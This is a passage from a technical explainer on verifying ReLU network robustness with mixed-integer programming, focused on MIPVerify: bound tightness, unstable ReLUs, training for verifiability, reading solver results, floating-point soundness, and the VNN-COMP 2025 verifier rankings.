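| 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.8 | −0.2 to 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 to 1 | −0.4 to 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Whole domain | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 |

The relaxation error for h₂ grows in proportion to the width of its range. Once the distance exceeds 0.3, h₁ also becomes unstable, which adds a second binary variable.

For a distance ε of up to 0.2, the true minimum of A − B is 0.5 − 2ε. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.5 − 4ε, and the relaxation gives one of 0.5 − 3ε. Interval arithmetic therefore proves robustness for distances below 0.125, and the relaxation does so for distances below about 0.167. From there up to the true limit of 0.25, the network is still robust, but a solver that uses the standard encoding has to branch to prove it.

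Tjeng and colleagues tested their optimizations by removing them one at a time. They used a classifier with 4,804 ReLUs for MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and set ε to 0.1. Times are averages per image.

| Removed | Computing bounds | Main solve | Total | Average nodes explored | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.44 s | 0.08 s | 3.52 s | 1.91 | 0% |
| Progressive tightening | 7.66 s | 0.11 s | 7.77 s | 1.91 | 0% |
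| Bounds specific to the small region | 1.49 s | 56.47 s | 57.96 s | 650 | 0.47% |
| Separate l and u | 4,465 s | 133 s | 4,598 s | 1,279 | 3.00% |

A node is one of the partial cases that the solver examines while branching. Removing progressive tightening does not change the number of nodes, as expected, because progressive tightening only reaches the same program sooner.

The third row shows the effect of region size most directly. Here Tjeng and colleagues computed one set of bounds that held for every image with pixels between 0 and 1, and reused it for each test image. Only the main solve used the limit of 0.1 around the image. The table leaves out the 3,593 seconds spent computing the shared bounds, which is about 0.36 seconds per image over a test set of 10,000. With these bounds, the main solve took about 700 times as long as before. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because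 the solver timed out on a few images after 1,200 seconds.

The same thing happens in the two-input network. If we check the square within distance 0.1 but use bounds from the whole domain, the relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.2 on A − B, so the solver has to branch. With bounds computed for the square, the relaxation gives 0.2. Even interval arithmetic gives 0.1, which is enough to prove that A stays above B without a solver.

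None of the four earlier MILP verifiers computed bounds for the small region alone. Tjeng and colleagues could not run those tools because the code was not public, so the ablation only suggests how much slower they would have been. The ablation also understates how long the solver would take on a property that itself covers a wide region, because such a property combines loose bounds with a large region to search, and the ablation kept the search region small.

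The MIPVerify tutorial varies the size of the region around an image of a 7. The nearest image that the network labels 9 is at an ℓ∞ distance of about 0.046. With no limit on the perturbation, finding it takes between 41 and 47 seconds. A limit of 0.15 does not reduce this time, but a limit of 0.05 reduces it to 14 seconds. With a limit of 0.03, the tool takes 0.63 seconds to prove that no such image exists. These results come from only one image and one small network, but they suggest that a region must be quite small before the tighter bounds help.

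### How many ReLUs remain unstable

The total number of ReLUs is a poor predictor of how long a proof will take. Tjeng and colleagues report these averages for networks trained to be robust. The first four rows and the last use ε = 0.1, or ε = 8/255 (about 0.03) for the color photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset.

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable | Labels ruled out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, digits, trained on a relaxation | 4,804 | 121 | 6.57 | 3.52 s |
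| Large convolutional, digits, trained on a relaxation | 48,064 | 312 | 6.87 | 46.33 s |
| Residual, photographs, trained on a relaxation | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.94 | 15.23 s |
| Small convolutional, digits, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.14 | 135.74 s |
| One hidden layer, digits, trained on a semidefinite relaxation | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312.43 s |

In the three networks at the top, at most 2.5% of the ReLUs are unstable. The network with only 500 ReLUs takes the longest, since more than half of them are unstable and no label is eliminated. The number of unstable ReLUs doesn't fully predict the solving time either, because the residual network has six times as many as the large digit classifier but takes a third of the time. Part of the reason may be that the residual network misclassifies 73% of the test photographs, which are therefore counterexamples without any perturbation.

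These low counts hold only near the distance for which the network was trained. Tjeng and colleagues varied ε for the small convolutional network in the first row and found that the number of ReLUs they could not prove stable rose sharply once ε passed 0.102. In two of the other networks, the number rose steadily. Training on a relaxation at ε = 0.1 thus seems to have made the ReLUs stable over almost exactly the region it covered.

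Another option is to train the network for a larger region instead. Networks with the same architecture, trained for distances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, had only 116, 151 and 173 unstable ReLUs at those distances. But their error rates on unaltered test images were 4.23%, 11.40% and 26.13%, compared with 1.89% for the original network.

### What training contributes

The two small convolutional networks in the table have the same architecture, and both had robust training for ε = 0.1. But one takes 39 times as long to verify as the other because their training minimized different quantities.

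The network that was faster to verify was trained to minimize an upper bound on its worst-case loss, computed from a linear relaxation. The slower one was trained on adversarial examples from a gradient attack, and the loss on such examples is a lower bound on the worst case. A likely explanation for the difference in speed is that unstable ReLUs loosen the relaxation, so minimizing the upper bound favors stable ReLUs, while training on attack examples does not directly favor them. The faster network was less accurate, however, with a test error of 1.89% against 0.96%.

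Xiao and colleagues aimed for stability directly. The product l·u is negative exactly when a ReLU is unstable, so they added the penalty

−tanh(1 + l·u)

to the training loss for each ReLU, with l and u from interval arithmetic. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, makes the penalty level off, so training gains little from pushing an already stable ReLU further from zero. Because interval arithmetic overestimates ranges, the penalty covers every unstable ReLU and some stable ones too.

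On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a strong training penalty on unstable ReLUs cut their number to 16% of what it had been and made the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues 65 times faster. Test accuracy fell by one percentage point. Weaker penalties lowered accuracy by less than half a point and made verification between 4 and 13 times faster across three values of ε. On CIFAR-10 the speedups were smaller, between 1.6 and 3.7 times, and at ε = 8/255 test accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%.

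Weights of zero also help, because they make the linear constraints shorter. Xiao and colleagues found that attack-based training alone produced a network for which the verifier could prove only 19% of images robust, even with an hour for each. After they added a penalty on the size of the weights and set the tiniest weights to zero, the verifier proved 89% of images robust within two minutes each. Tjeng and colleagues took the slow 500-ReLU network after training and set the smallest 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's to zero. The average time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

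### What a wide region costs

A rule about all inputs of some kind, such as every input in which x₁ exceeds x₂, usually covers a far larger region than a robustness check. Verifying it therefore loses most of these advantages, because more ReLUs are unstable, their relaxations are looser, and fewer labels can be ruled out.

Training cannot remove this problem entirely. A ReLU that is stable over the whole domain is linear there, so a network made only of such ReLUs is linear too. A network can be stable near each image and still compute a complicated function overall if different ReLUs are active for different images, but those ReLUs become unstable when a single query covers many images.

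In the worst case, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes, a verifier may have to examine all 2ᵁ combinations of cases for U unstable ReLUs. This is true for input regions of any size. By this measure, the harder of the two small convolutional networks should take 2⁴²⁵ times as long as the easier one, but it took only 39 times as long. The worst-case estimate is a poor predictor of solving time for a trained network.

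Still, no known method avoids exponential growth in general. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large family of problems with no known fast general algorithm. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) examines whether the hard cases depend on precisely chosen weights. It proves that small random changes to the weights do not guarantee a fast exact solution for every network. The theorem concerns worst-case networks, so it does not predict how long a trained network will take to verify. It also does not rule out fast algorithms for networks with a limited number of unstable ReLUs.

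Wide regions are feasible for some networks. Engineers sometimes replace a function that is unknown or hard to evaluate with a small network, called a surrogate, and search for the surrogate's best input over an entire box of inputs. In *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, Tsay (2026) trains such networks with penalties on the width of the bounds, the number of unstable ReLUs and the looseness of the relaxation. The penalties cut MILP solving times by up to four orders of magnitude while keeping the surrogates' accuracy competitive. One of the test networks had two inputs and two layers of 32 ReLUs, which is much smaller than a typical image classifier.

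Another option is to divide a wide region into small boxes and run a separate query for each, which restores the tight bounds. If each box extends 0.1 from its center in every direction, covering the domain takes 25 boxes for two inputs between 0 and 1, and 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, for 784 pixels with the same range.

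## What MIPVerify accepts and what its answers mean

A MIPVerify user calls one function, `find_adversarial_example`, with a network, an input and the labels to look for. The tool then builds the mixed-integer program, solves it and returns the result. This makes robustness checks easy to set up, but the function offers no direct way to state many other properties that the encoding could handle.

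### The function's arguments

Five arguments are required and eight are optional.

| Argument | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `nn` | The network | Required |
| `input` | The original image or other input | Required |
| `target_selection` | The labels that the altered input may receive | Required |
| `optimizer` | The solver, such as Gurobi or HiGHS | Required |
| `main_solve_options` | Solver settings, such as a time limit | Required |
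| `invert_target_selection` | Whether to target every label except those listed | No |
| `pp` | The perturbation family, meaning the changes that the solver may make | Unrestricted |
| `norm_order` | The norm that measures the change: 1, 2 or infinity | 1 |
| `adversarial_example_objective` | Whether to find the "closest" or the "worst" example | Closest |
| `tightening_algorithm` | The method for bounding each ReLU's input | Full MILP |
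| `tightening_options` | Solver settings for those bounds | 20 seconds per bound |
| `solve_if_predicted_in_targeted` | Whether to build the program even if the original input already has a target label | Yes |
| `margin` | The lead that the target label's score must have | 0 |

The perturbation family can allow any image, or it can limit the change in each pixel to a chosen ℓ∞ distance. A third family allows only blurring. With a 5-by-5 blur, each new pixel is a weighted sum of the 25 original pixels in the square centered on it, with the same weights across the whole image. The original pixels are fixed numbers, so the new image depends linearly on the weights and the problem is still a MILP.

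The user chooses the norm separately from the perturbation family, which defines the allowed altered inputs. The norm determines which of those inputs is closest to the original. For example, a user could limit each pixel's change to 0.05 and minimize the total change. The default norm is ℓ₁, so anyone who wants the usual ℓ∞ distance must specify it.

The two-input network from earlier shows how the objective and the margin work. The input is (0.8, 0.2), the target is B, and each of the input's two values can change by up to 0.3. The closest example is at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.25, where A and B tie. The worst example has the largest lead for B, such as (1, 0.5), where B wins by 0.1. If the user asks for the closest example with a margin of 0.05, the distance rises to 0.275 and B wins instead of tying.

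These arguments assume a classifier and a known example. The targets are positions in a list of scores, and the margin and the "worst" objective both compare scores. The distance is measured from an original input, and the blur and the ℓ∞ limit are also defined relative to that input. The function requires an original input even with the unrestricted family, where the allowed region does not depend on it.

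### A worked example

MIPVerify's *Quickstart* tutorial uses a small network and the first image in the MNIST test set, a 7. The network turns the image's 784 pixels into 40 numbers, then 20, then ten scores, with ReLUs after the first two steps. MIPVerify numbers labels from 1, so the user enters 10 to look for a 9.

The tutorial limits the change in each pixel to 0.15 and searches for the nearest image with various labels.

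| Target | ℓ∞ distance to the nearest example | Solving time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.104073 | 532 s |
| 9 | 0.046085 | 45 s |
| 8 or 9 | 0.046085 | 24 s |
| Anything but 7 | 0.046085 | 102 s |

The last row gives the minimum adversarial distortion for this image, and the nearest wrong label is 9. Searching for 8 and 9 together took less time than searching for either alone, probably because once the solver finds a nearby 9, it can discard everything farther away and doesn't have to compute the exact distance to the nearest 8.

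In an ordinary image file with 256 grey levels, 0.046085 corresponds to a change of about 11.75 levels. The solver treats brightness as continuous, so such a file may not be able to store the exact nearest adversarial example. The proof still covers every image the file can store, so changing each pixel by 11 levels or fewer cannot make this network classify this 7 as another digit.

When the tutorial lowers the limit to 0.03, the solver reports "infeasible or unbounded" because it stopped before determining which applied. "Unbounded" would mean that the distance could fall indefinitely, but a distance cannot be negative, so the program must be infeasible. This proves that no input within 0.03 is labelled 9. The run covers only that label, but the search over all wrong labels found nothing closer than 0.046085, so the other wrong labels are also impossible within 0.03.

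For the same image, the smallest total change (ℓ₁ distance) that produces a 9 is 4.641859. Each pixel can change by at most 1, so changing only four pixels cannot produce a 9. The smallest ℓ₂ distance is 0.705367, which took 815 seconds to find because the objective is quadratic.

The unlimited search has 60 binary variables, one for each of the network's ReLUs, so every ReLU is unstable when the input can be any image. A verifier checking a rule about all images would also have to treat every ReLU as unstable, even in a network this small.

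### What the function has no argument for

The function's arguments cannot express a rule that links inputs, such as x₁ ≥ x₂ + 0.6, or a separate range for each input. They also cannot set a numeric limit on an output, because the function only compares scores with one another. The function applies the network to a single unknown input, so it cannot check a relational property, which compares the network's outputs on two or more inputs. ModelVerification.jl, another Julia verifier, accepts polytopes as input sets and polytopes or their complements as output sets, according to its *Input-Output Specification*. Many other tools use VNN-LIB, a standard file format for such constraints.

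Users can sometimes check a numeric limit by rewriting it as a comparison between labels. For example, to prove that the output of Bollig's second network stays below 12 when both inputs are between 0 and 10, we can add a second output that always equals 12. We do this by giving the last layer an extra row of zero weights and a constant of 12. The two outputs can then be treated as labels, and the first scores at least as high as the second exactly when the original output is at least 12. If we target the first label and leave the perturbation unrestricted, the program should have no solution, because the output's true maximum is 10.853. Any point can serve as the original input, because the choice no longer affects the verdict.

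This trick follows from the function's definition but is not a documented use. It shows that the function can be used for more than robustness checks, although the user has to work around its assumptions.

### Adding constraints by hand

MIPVerify builds its programs with JuMP, a Julia package for writing optimization problems. The function returns a dictionary that includes the JuMP model and the model's expressions for the altered input and the output scores. A user should therefore be able to add linear constraints to the model, or replace its objective, and solve it again. This is an inference from how the package works, and none of the tutorials MIPVerify lists covers it.

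Suppose the two-input network must answer A whenever x₁ exceeds x₂ by at least 0.6. We call the function with B as the target and no limit on the change, then add the constraint x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.6 and solve again. There is no solution, so the rule holds for every pair of inputs between 0 and 1. If we replace 0.6 with 0.5, there is a solution, for example (1, 0.5), where A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.6.

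The bounds on the ReLUs come from the first call, before we added the constraint. They are still valid, because a constraint can only remove inputs. Any value that a ReLU can receive in the smaller region is one that it could already receive in the larger one. But the old bounds are looser than they need to be:

| | Old bounds | Bounds for the rule's region |
|---|---|---|
| Input to h₁ | −1 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |
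| Input to h₂ | −1 to 1 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| Relaxation's lower bound on A − B | −0.2 | 0.1 |

The solver has to branch to prove the rule with the old bounds, but with new ones h₁ becomes stable and the relaxation proves the rule immediately. In a large network, this difference could decide whether the solver finishes. The user can get somewhat tighter bounds by starting from a smaller region that still contains every input the rule covers. Here, calling the function with a limit of 0.2 around (0.8, 0.2) would be enough.

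Widening the region after the first call is unsafe. For instance, if someone removed the 0.03 limit from the model of the 7, a ReLU could receive values outside its old bounds, and the proof would no longer be valid.

The model also still requires at least one target label to score at least as high as every non-target label, which is an unwanted restriction if the new property isn't about labels. One way to remove it is to target every label, which leaves no non-target labels to compare against. By default the tool still builds the model in this case, even though the nearest "example" is the original input itself.

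A user who needs more freedom can work with the layers directly. According to MIPVerify's *Layers*, a layer returns numbers when it receives numbers, but when it receives JuMP variables, it returns new variables and adds the constraints that connect them. A user could presumably pass two sets of input variables through the same network and compare the outputs in one program, but they would then be writing their own verifier with MIPVerify's encoding.

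### Networks and inputs

MIPVerify supports fully connected and convolutional layers, ReLUs, pooling over non-overlapping blocks, normalization, and the skip connections that residual networks use. It also has a masked ReLU, which lets the user declare that particular units always output zero or always pass their input through. The supported operations do not include smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, or attention layers, which are central to language models.

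Users normally train a network elsewhere and then import its weights into MIPVerify. *Helpers for importing individual layers* describes functions that read one layer at a time from a dictionary of weights and check each layer's size against the size the user expects. The training library PyTorch stores the weight matrix of a fully connected layer with its rows and columns swapped relative to MIPVerify. If a user forgets to transpose a square matrix, the size check would still pass, and MIPVerify would verify a different network from the one the user trained. The MIPVerify documentation recommends first measuring the imported network's accuracy on test images, which would usually expose such an error.

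Inputs should lie between 0 and 1, as they do in the tool's image datasets, and the function has no argument for another range. For other kinds of data, the user can rescale the inputs and adjust the first layer. If one input is a temperature between −20 and 40 degrees, we can write it as 60z − 20, where z is between 0 and 1. We then multiply the first layer's weights for that input by 60 and subtract 20 times the original weights from the layer's biases. A change of 0.05 in z corresponds to a change of 3 degrees.

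MIPVerify is a small research package that still receives some maintenance. Ecosyste.ms' *MIPVerify*, a registry entry from 2024, lists 273 commits by six people and a latest release that was then two months old. The newest release listed in the MIPVerify repository is version 0.5.4. The development documentation describes functions for converting weights from PyTorch and from Flux, a Julia library. These functions are missing from the release's *Layers* page, which suggests that work continued after the release. The tutorial's timings are older, since they come from Gurobi 9.0.2, while the installation instructions now refer to Gurobi 11.

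### Reading a result

While it searches for the closest example, the solver tracks the distance to the best one found so far and a proven lower bound on the distance to any example. The MIPVerify tutorial stops the search for a 9 in several ways, and the results show why a user should look at both numbers as well as the status.

| Setting | Status | Best example | Proven lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
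| Run to the end | Optimal | 0.046085 | 0.046085 |
| Stop after 10 seconds | Time limit | 0.205102 | 0 |
| Stop once the lower bound passes 0.02 | Objective limit | 0.053755 | 0.020844 |
| Stop once an example is closer than 0.2 | Objective limit | 0.147639 | 0 |
| Accept a gap of 40% between the two numbers | Optimal | 0.046085 | 0.028956 |

The run that stopped after ten seconds found a real adversarial example but proved nothing about closer ones. Only one of the two runs that ended with "objective limit" proved anything about robustness. It showed that no 9 lies within about 0.0208. In the last row, "optimal" means only that the solver reached the accuracy the user requested. The example it found is in fact the closest one, but this run alone does not rule out another as close as 0.029. With the default settings, "optimal" means that the two numbers agree to within 0.01%.

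To check robustness at a fixed distance, the user limits the perturbation to that distance and targets every wrong label. The verdict is "holds" if the mixed-integer program has no solution, "violated" if the solver finds an example that really changes the label, and "unknown" if time runs out first.

MIPVerify's *Batch Processing* describes a function that runs such checks over a whole dataset, targeting every label except the true one. The function saves its results to a file, so a user can stop and restart a long run. One option reruns only the ambiguous cases, where the solver found no counterexample but did not prove that none exists. Another reruns the cases where the solver found a counterexample but did not prove that it was the closest. This second option improves the measured distance but cannot turn a violation into a proof of robustness, unless the counterexample was a numerical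 error.

### Ties and tolerances

MIPVerify's *Interpreting the output of find_adversarial_example* shows a tie for the 7. In the solver's result, the scores for 7 and 9 are both about 4.288, and 7 is ahead by less than 10⁻¹⁴. When the tutorial runs the network on the same image, 9 is ahead by a similarly small amount. The tutorial also shows that the altered image does not exactly equal the original plus the reported change, presumably because of rounding.

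Users who need an image that clearly receives the wrong label can set a small positive margin, but this weakens the proof when the solver finds no solution. With a margin of 0.05, "no solution" means that no wrong label leads by 0.05 or more, but a wrong label could still win by less.

Solvers also accept tiny violations of the constraints. Suppose a solver treats a value of 0.00001 for the binary variable a as zero. For a ReLU with an upper bound u of 400, the constraint y ≤ u·a then allows an output of 0.004 where the true output is zero. An error like this can produce a false counterexample, which the user can detect by running the network on it. Tighter bounds reduce the error because they make u smaller.

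When the solver wrongly reports "no solution", it returns no input that could be checked to reveal the error. According to its documentation, MIPVerify guards against some solver errors while computing the ReLU bounds. It stops with an error if a supposedly optimal bound is worse than the one from interval arithmetic, and it uses the interval bound if the solver ends in an unexpected state. These checks catch some solver failures, but they do not confirm the final verdict.

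### Proofs about real numbers

Even a flawless solver would prove properties only of an idealized network that computes with exact real numbers. Actual networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. Tsao and Talbot (2026) note in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that this format cannot represent even 0.1 exactly, and that rounding errors can make verification unreliable.

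Rounding also makes the order of operations matter. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³. The exact answer is 1, but a computer working from left to right in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic gets 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 has too many digits to store and is rounded down to 2⁵³. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. Different hardware and software add up a layer's terms in different orders, so the same weights can produce slightly different scores on two machines.

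The precision can differ as well. The weights in MIPVerify's tutorial *Importing your own neural net* are 32-bit numbers, while JuMP uses 64-bit coefficients by default. JuMP can also store coefficients as exact fractions, but a proof in exact arithmetic would still apply to the idealized network, not the program that runs.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows how rounding can break a property that is true in exact arithmetic. The output of the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), should never fall as the input rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, raising the input from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.9374999. Manino and colleagues consider such discrepancies large enough to invalidate many existing safety proofs, and researchers have shown that even exact verifiers can return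 wrong verdicts for numerical reasons.

One response is to verify the network's code directly, using existing general-purpose tools that prove properties of C programs and take rounding into account. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 pieces of neural network code, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answer for each piece in advance because they had either built it to have that answer or checked by other means, such as trying every input.

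On average, the software verifiers gave the right verdict in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and no usable answer in about 86%. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Some of the code uses mathematical functions that the verifiers don't fully support, but supplying explicit code for those functions made little difference. The verifiers have improved over the years, though not steadily. For now, they account for rounding but cannot handle most networks, while tools such as MIPVerify can handle larger networks but ignore rounding in the deployed code.

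Researchers are also trying to make verifiers themselves account for rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) accounts for it in a different kind of robustness proof from MIPVerify's, and cites work on sound floating-point verification with MILPs.

A user can check how narrowly a proof succeeds by having the solver search for an input where a wrong label's score trails the true label's by no more than 0.01. Setting the margin to −0.01 would do this, if the function accepts negative values. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the true label always leads by more than 0.01, and rounding errors smaller than that cannot reverse the result. The user would still have to trust the solver and know how large the rounding errors in the deployed network can be.

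## What exact solving showed about robustness, and which tools lead now

A classifier's adversarial error is the share of test images that it gets wrong under at least one allowed perturbation. Successful attacks give a lower bound on this share, and proofs of robustness give an upper bound. Researchers once knew only that the true figure lay between the two. Tjeng and colleagues used MIPVerify to find the exact figure for several digit classifiers, and they report being the first to do so for ℓ∞ perturbations.

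### Exact error rates in 2019

They ran the verifier on the full test set for each network, using eight virtual processors and a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. For comparison, they ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a strong gradient attack, and looked up the best published upper bound for the same network.

| Network | ε | PGD's lower limit | MIPVerify's lower limit | MIPVerify's upper limit | Best earlier upper limit |
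|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, digits | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| Same design, trained for 0.2 | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| Same design, trained for 0.3 | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| Same design, trained for 0.4 | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 48.98% | 62.49% |
| One hidden layer, digits | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36% | 30.81% | 34.77% |
| Residual, photographs | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29% | 77.60% | 78.52% |

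In the first row, exactly 438 of the 10,000 test images have an adversarial example within 0.1, including those the network misclassifies without any perturbation. PGD found 411 of the 438 and missed 27. The earlier proofs left 582 images uncertified, including those 411, so the network's robustness was unknown for the other 171. MIPVerify decided all of them in about ten hours.

The solver timed out on only 0.31% of the residual network's images, so exact solving can work on a network with over 100,000 ReLUs, although this one classifies images poorly.

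For the network with one hidden layer, 1,645 images remained undecided. The incomplete verifier its designers had built for it proved 372 of these robust, so combining the two sets of proofs would lower the upper limit to 27.09%. For the version with most first-layer weights set to zero, the range narrowed to between 15.03% and 18.26%.

These results also depended on a good commercial solver. For the network in the first row, Gurobi gave the exact answer. The free solver Cbc gave a range of 4.30% to 4.82%, and GLPK, also free, gave 3.50% to 7.30%, which is wider than the range PGD and the earlier proofs had already established.

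### Why attacks miss examples near the edge

PGD starts at a random point within the allowed distance of the image and repeatedly steps in the direction that most favors a wrong label. If a step leaves the allowed region, PGD moves back to the nearest point inside. It succeeds only if the steps from that starting point lead to an adversarial example.

Fewer starting points are likely to lead PGD to an adversarial example when the nearest one is close to the edge of the allowed region, because the wrong label then covers only a small part of the region. In the two-input network, the nearest adversarial example to (0.8, 0.2) is 0.25 away. Label B covers about 10% of the allowed square if each input can move by 0.3, but only about 2% if each can move by 0.26. PGD would still succeed in this simple network, because the gradient leads to B from everywhere in the square. A large network has many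 more linear pieces, and the search can get stuck before it reaches the wrong label.

Tjeng and colleagues could test this explanation because they knew the exact distances. For the four small convolutional networks in the table, they grouped the vulnerable images by minimum adversarial distortion and ran PGD once on each image. PGD nearly always succeeded when the distortion was small, but its success rate fell sharply as the distortion approached ε. At equal distortions well below ε, it also did worse on the networks trained for larger perturbations. More random starts would have found more adversarial examples, so the experiment is better evidence of the pattern than of the best an attack can do.

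The pattern implies that a network can appear robust when it is not. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could train a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the distance tested. PGD would miss many of them.

### The comparison with Reluplex

Before MIPVerify, the leading exact verifier was Reluplex, one of the tools that write each ReLU's two cases as alternatives in a logical formula. MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster at finding the nearest example, under the ℓ∞ norm, that a network gives a chosen wrong label. The networks were small digit classifiers with two or three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each. Tjeng and colleagues did not run Reluplex themselves but used times that Weng and colleagues had published in 2018. Different hardware may therefore explain some of the speedup, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of 100 on its own.

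They also used these networks to measure how far the distances certified by incomplete verifiers fall short of the true minimum distortion. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the best certified distance was less than half of the true minimum, on average over 100 images. These networks weren't trained to suit a particular verifier, and incomplete verifiers perform worse on such networks than on networks trained for them.

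### Linear bounds with branch and bound

The leading approach is now branch and bound with a fast approximate verifier, rather than handing the whole problem to a MILP solver. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, call it the state of the art and describe exact encodings as too slow for large networks. MILP solvers also split the problem into cases, but they solve a linear program for each one. The newer tools bound each case by carrying linear functions through the network, which is much faster.

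The two-input network is small enough to show one round of this. At (0.5, 0.7), score A is 0 and score B is 0.3, so the label is B. Suppose we want to prove that it stays B when each input moves by up to 0.2. Then x₁ is between 0.3 and 0.7, x₂ is between 0.5 and 0.9, and the quantity to bound from below is

B − A = h₂ − h₁ + 0.1.

The input to h₁ ranges from −0.6 to 0.2 and the input to h₂ from −0.2 to 0.6, so both ReLUs are unstable.

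**Bound.** The verifier replaces each unstable ReLU with a straight line on the safe side. Since h₁ lowers B − A, it needs a line above it, and the top edge of the triangle gives h₁ ≤ 0.25(x₁ − x₂) + 0.15. Since h₂ raises B − A, it needs a line below it. Any line h₂ ≥ α(x₁ + x₂ − 1) will do, as long as the slope α is between 0 and 1. Substituting both lines gives

B − A ≥ (α − 0.25)x₁ + (α + 0.25)x₂ − α − 0.05.

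The signs of the two coefficients determine which corner of the square gives the smallest value. With α = 0 the bound is −0.1, and with α = 1 it is −0.2. The best choice is α = 0.25, which gives −0.05. This equals the bound from the linear program, but it is still negative, so the verifier has to split.

The verifier then splits on h₁ and bounds each case again. If h₁ is on, it equals x₁ − x₂. With α = 1, the bound becomes 2x₂ − 0.9, which is at least 0.1 because x₂ is at least 0.5. If h₁ is off, it is zero, and α = 0 gives a bound of 0.1. Both bounds are positive, so the label is B throughout the square. The verifier computed three bounds in total and did not need to split on h₂.

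Splitting h₂ first would have been a worse choice. If h₂ is off, the line for h₁ gives

B − A ≥ −0.25x₁ + 0.25x₂ − 0.05,

whose smallest value on the square is −0.1, at (0.7, 0.5). But h₂ is on at that corner, so the corner does not belong to this case. To take the condition into account, the verifier adds β(x₁ + x₂ − 1) to the right-hand side, where β is zero or more. The expression in brackets is never positive when h₂ is off, so the addition keeps the bound valid. With β = 0.25, the bound improves to −0.05. The case where h₂ is on also reaches only −0.05. Unless the verifier recomputes the range of h₁ after the split, it must now split h₁ in both cases and ends up computing seven bounds.

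These two adjustable numbers give the verifier α,β-CROWN its name. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the verifier tunes its bounds by gradient ascent and builds the conditions from each split into the bounds. In a large network, the substitutions become matrix multiplications, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly and for many cases at once. The bounds can be looser than a MILP solver's, so the search may need more cases, but each case takes far less time. The search remains exact in principle because a ReLU network is linear once every unstable ReLU has been split.

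When a counterexample exists, the order of the cases also matters. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a small network has a first bound of −2.1, and one split gives two cases with bounds of −2 and −1.8. A verifier that takes cases in the order they arise splits both and finds a counterexample after computing seven bounds. Their method, Oliva, splits the case with the lower bound first and finds one after five. Across 690 problems, they report speedups of up to 25 times on digits and 80 times on photographs. The method helps most on problems that have a counterexample, because without one the verifier must settle every case regardless of order.

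### Where mixed-integer programs survive

For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer program, with ReLU bounds computed by its own fast method. Like MILP solvers, it also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that exclude false solutions. Two newer verifiers, Bright and Vibecheck, also combine the approaches. Ladner and colleagues report that Bright can pass individual cases to a MILP solver under certain conditions, and that Vibecheck includes MILP solving among several methods.

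MIPVerify did not take part in the 2025 or 2026 competition, and no entrant described itself as relying on a MILP solver alone.

### The 2025 competition

Eight teams entered VNN-COMP 2025, and one withdrew during the evaluation. The organizers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Each team could choose a machine with a GPU or one with more processors and memory but no GPU. Teams had to finalize their tools' settings before the organizers published the final test problems.

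The problems come in benchmarks, which are sets of related problems with a combined time limit of about six hours. The entrants vote on which to include. In 2025, the 16 benchmarks that received votes from at least half of the entrants formed the regular track, and nine others formed an extended track.

Under the scoring described earlier, one wrong answer canceled the points from 15 correct ones. Tools earned no extra points for finishing before the time limit. If two tools disagreed, the one that answered "violated" had to produce a valid counterexample. The organizers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, which made the maximum 1,600 for the regular track.

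| Place | Tool | Main method | Score | Problems solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 |
| 2 | NeuralSAT | Logical search that learns from failed cases | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 |
| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 |
| 4 | CORA | Zonotopes, splitting inputs and ReLUs | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 |
| 5 | NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 |
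| 6 | nnenum | Star sets | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 |
| 7 | SobolBox | Sampling and local search | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 |

Zonotopes and star sets are geometric shapes that a verifier passes through the network layer by layer, with the shape at each layer containing every value that layer can produce. NNV solved about 500 fewer problems than nnenum but ranked higher, because every benchmark counts equally and NNV took part in 15 while nnenum took part in only 11.

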